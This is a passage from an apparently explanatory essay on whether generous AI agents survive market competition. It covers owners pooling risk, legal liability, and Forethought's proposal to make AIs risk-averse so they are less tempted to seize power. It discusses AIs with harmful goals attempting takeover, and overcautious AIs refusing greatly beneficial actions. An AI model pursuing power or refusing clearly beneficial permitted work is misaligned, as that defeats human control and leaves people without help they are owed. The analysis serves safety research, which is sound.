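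It wouldn't protect the agent from competition, though, because a rival that gives less still has more to spend on growth. Even if the model stays the same, its behaviour can change. Pilgrim and colleagues used the same model throughout, yet selection on prompts alone made one population accurate and another nearly always wrong. A firm could leave a generous model untouched and still end up using prompts that told it not to help. Training might make a model refuse such prompts, but customers who didn't want to pay for its generosity could then choose another model.

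### Who absorbs the losses?

An AI agent's owner can top up its budget, and an owner with many agents can also pool risk in a way no individual can. Suppose 10,000 agents each make the cook's commitment to a tenant, risking up to $2,000. The expected total cost is $5.75 million, and if tenants default independently, the standard deviation is only about $33,000, so the owner can treat the programme as a nearly fixed expense.

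But copies tend to make the same mistakes, as Hadfield and Koh warn. A swindler who can fool one of the agents can probably fool them all, and if every tenant defaulted, the owner would owe $20 million. Among 10,000 human cooks, some would probably recognize the trick.

The owner also has to be willing to pay. If she stops, the agents stop helping however benevolent they are, so continued giving depends on what she can afford. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways for the law to assign an agent's liabilities. It could require a registered person or company to answer for everything the agent does, which would give owners a reason to forbid risky favours. Or it could treat the agent as a legal person with its own assets, which a court could seize, so the agent itself could be ruined.

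A benevolent AI agent might become rich enough to absorb almost any loss. Whether that wealth would keep it in the market depends on how the market replaces agents. In the market with fines for errors, only bankrupt agents lost their places. By the end, the average agent made about 70 units a round, so one that gave away 20 could usually have stayed solvent and kept its place. But it would have been copied less often than its rivals, because it would have needed to be 4 percentage points more accurate to match their profits. In a market that regularly replaced the least profitable agents, it could lose its place even while solvent.

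The generous invoicing agents never lose money. They grow by 8 per cent a month, although their share of the total falls. Competition removes them only if customers, computing power or something else they need runs short.

### Would more cautious AIs be less generous?

Some researchers want to make AIs care more about losses. The research organisation Forethought proposes this to prevent AIs with harmful goals from trying to seize power. A sufficiently cautious AI would rather have a modest payment that it is likely to receive than a smaller chance of controlling everything. Forethought suggests aiming for the utility function

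u = 1 − e^(−αx)

where x is the AI's wealth in dollars and α measures its risk aversion. With α = 0.01, the AI prefers a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of unlimited wealth.

Under this function, unlike logarithmic utility, the AI takes no more risk as it gets richer. If helping has an uncertain cost L, the equivalent sure loss is

(1/α) × ln E(e^(αL))

which doesn't depend on wealth, or on whether the AI's other income is steady. The table applies this to the rent guarantee and to a favour a hundredth of its size, which costs $5 and has a one-in-twenty chance of costing $15 more.

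| Equivalent sure loss | Small favour | Rent guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average cost, for comparison | $5.75 | $575 |
| AI with α = 0.01, any wealth | $5.81 | $1,700 |
| AI with α = 0.000001, any wealth | $5.75 | $575 |
| Person with $2,050, logarithmic utility | $5.75 | $745 |
| Person with $205,000, logarithmic utility | $5.75 | $575 |

Caution barely affects the small favour. But an AI with α = 0.01 would treat the guarantee as if it cost three times its average, even if the AI had a billion dollars, so wealth would no longer make risky help look safer. The much lower value of α avoids this, and Forethought considers it workable too, although buying the AI's cooperation in the same situation would then take about $4 million instead of $394.

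An AI may still help when the price is high. Suppose the AI with α = 0.01 also gains 0.00001 units of utility from each dollar of benefit to someone else. Each extra dollar of its own is worth less to it as its wealth grows, so it would rather give away everything above about $690. It would accept a certain cost of $575 to provide $575 of benefit once it had about $1,090. For the rent guarantee, which has the same average cost and benefit, it would wait until it had about $2,220. Caution makes this AI build a larger reserve before it takes on risky help, without changing how much it values benefits to others.

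Freundt and Lange's students fit this pattern, since the risk-averse ones gave more than the others when giving was safe. Training could still change generosity by accident, much as selecting for brevity ruined the agents' arithmetic. Forethought warns that rewarding caution might make agents timid or easily satisfied. Timid agents might avoid strangers' problems, while easily satisfied ones might give more away. Researchers could test for such changes by having agents play the Hamburg game before and after this training.

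An AI that cared only about human welfare wouldn't feel giving as a loss, if it felt anything, because its money would be for helping people. But it might become too cautious about how to help. It could choose a certain $10,000 for bed nets over a one-in-ten chance of $200,000, and so do half as much good on average. Forethought worries about a larger version of this problem, in which the AI refuses to do something that would almost certainly benefit people greatly because it slightly raises the risk of a catastrophe. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of caution with a goal of maximising welfare without other constraints.

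Competition could also remove cautious agents. Suppose ten of the twenty agents in a market take a guaranteed $40 and the other ten take an even chance of $100 or nothing. On average five gamblers win, enough to fill all five places from which Pilgrim and colleagues chose the next parents. Developers who wanted cautious or generous agents would then have to choose which ones to copy, instead of copying the most profitable. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, *Evolvable AI* calls for human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be "absolute and complete".
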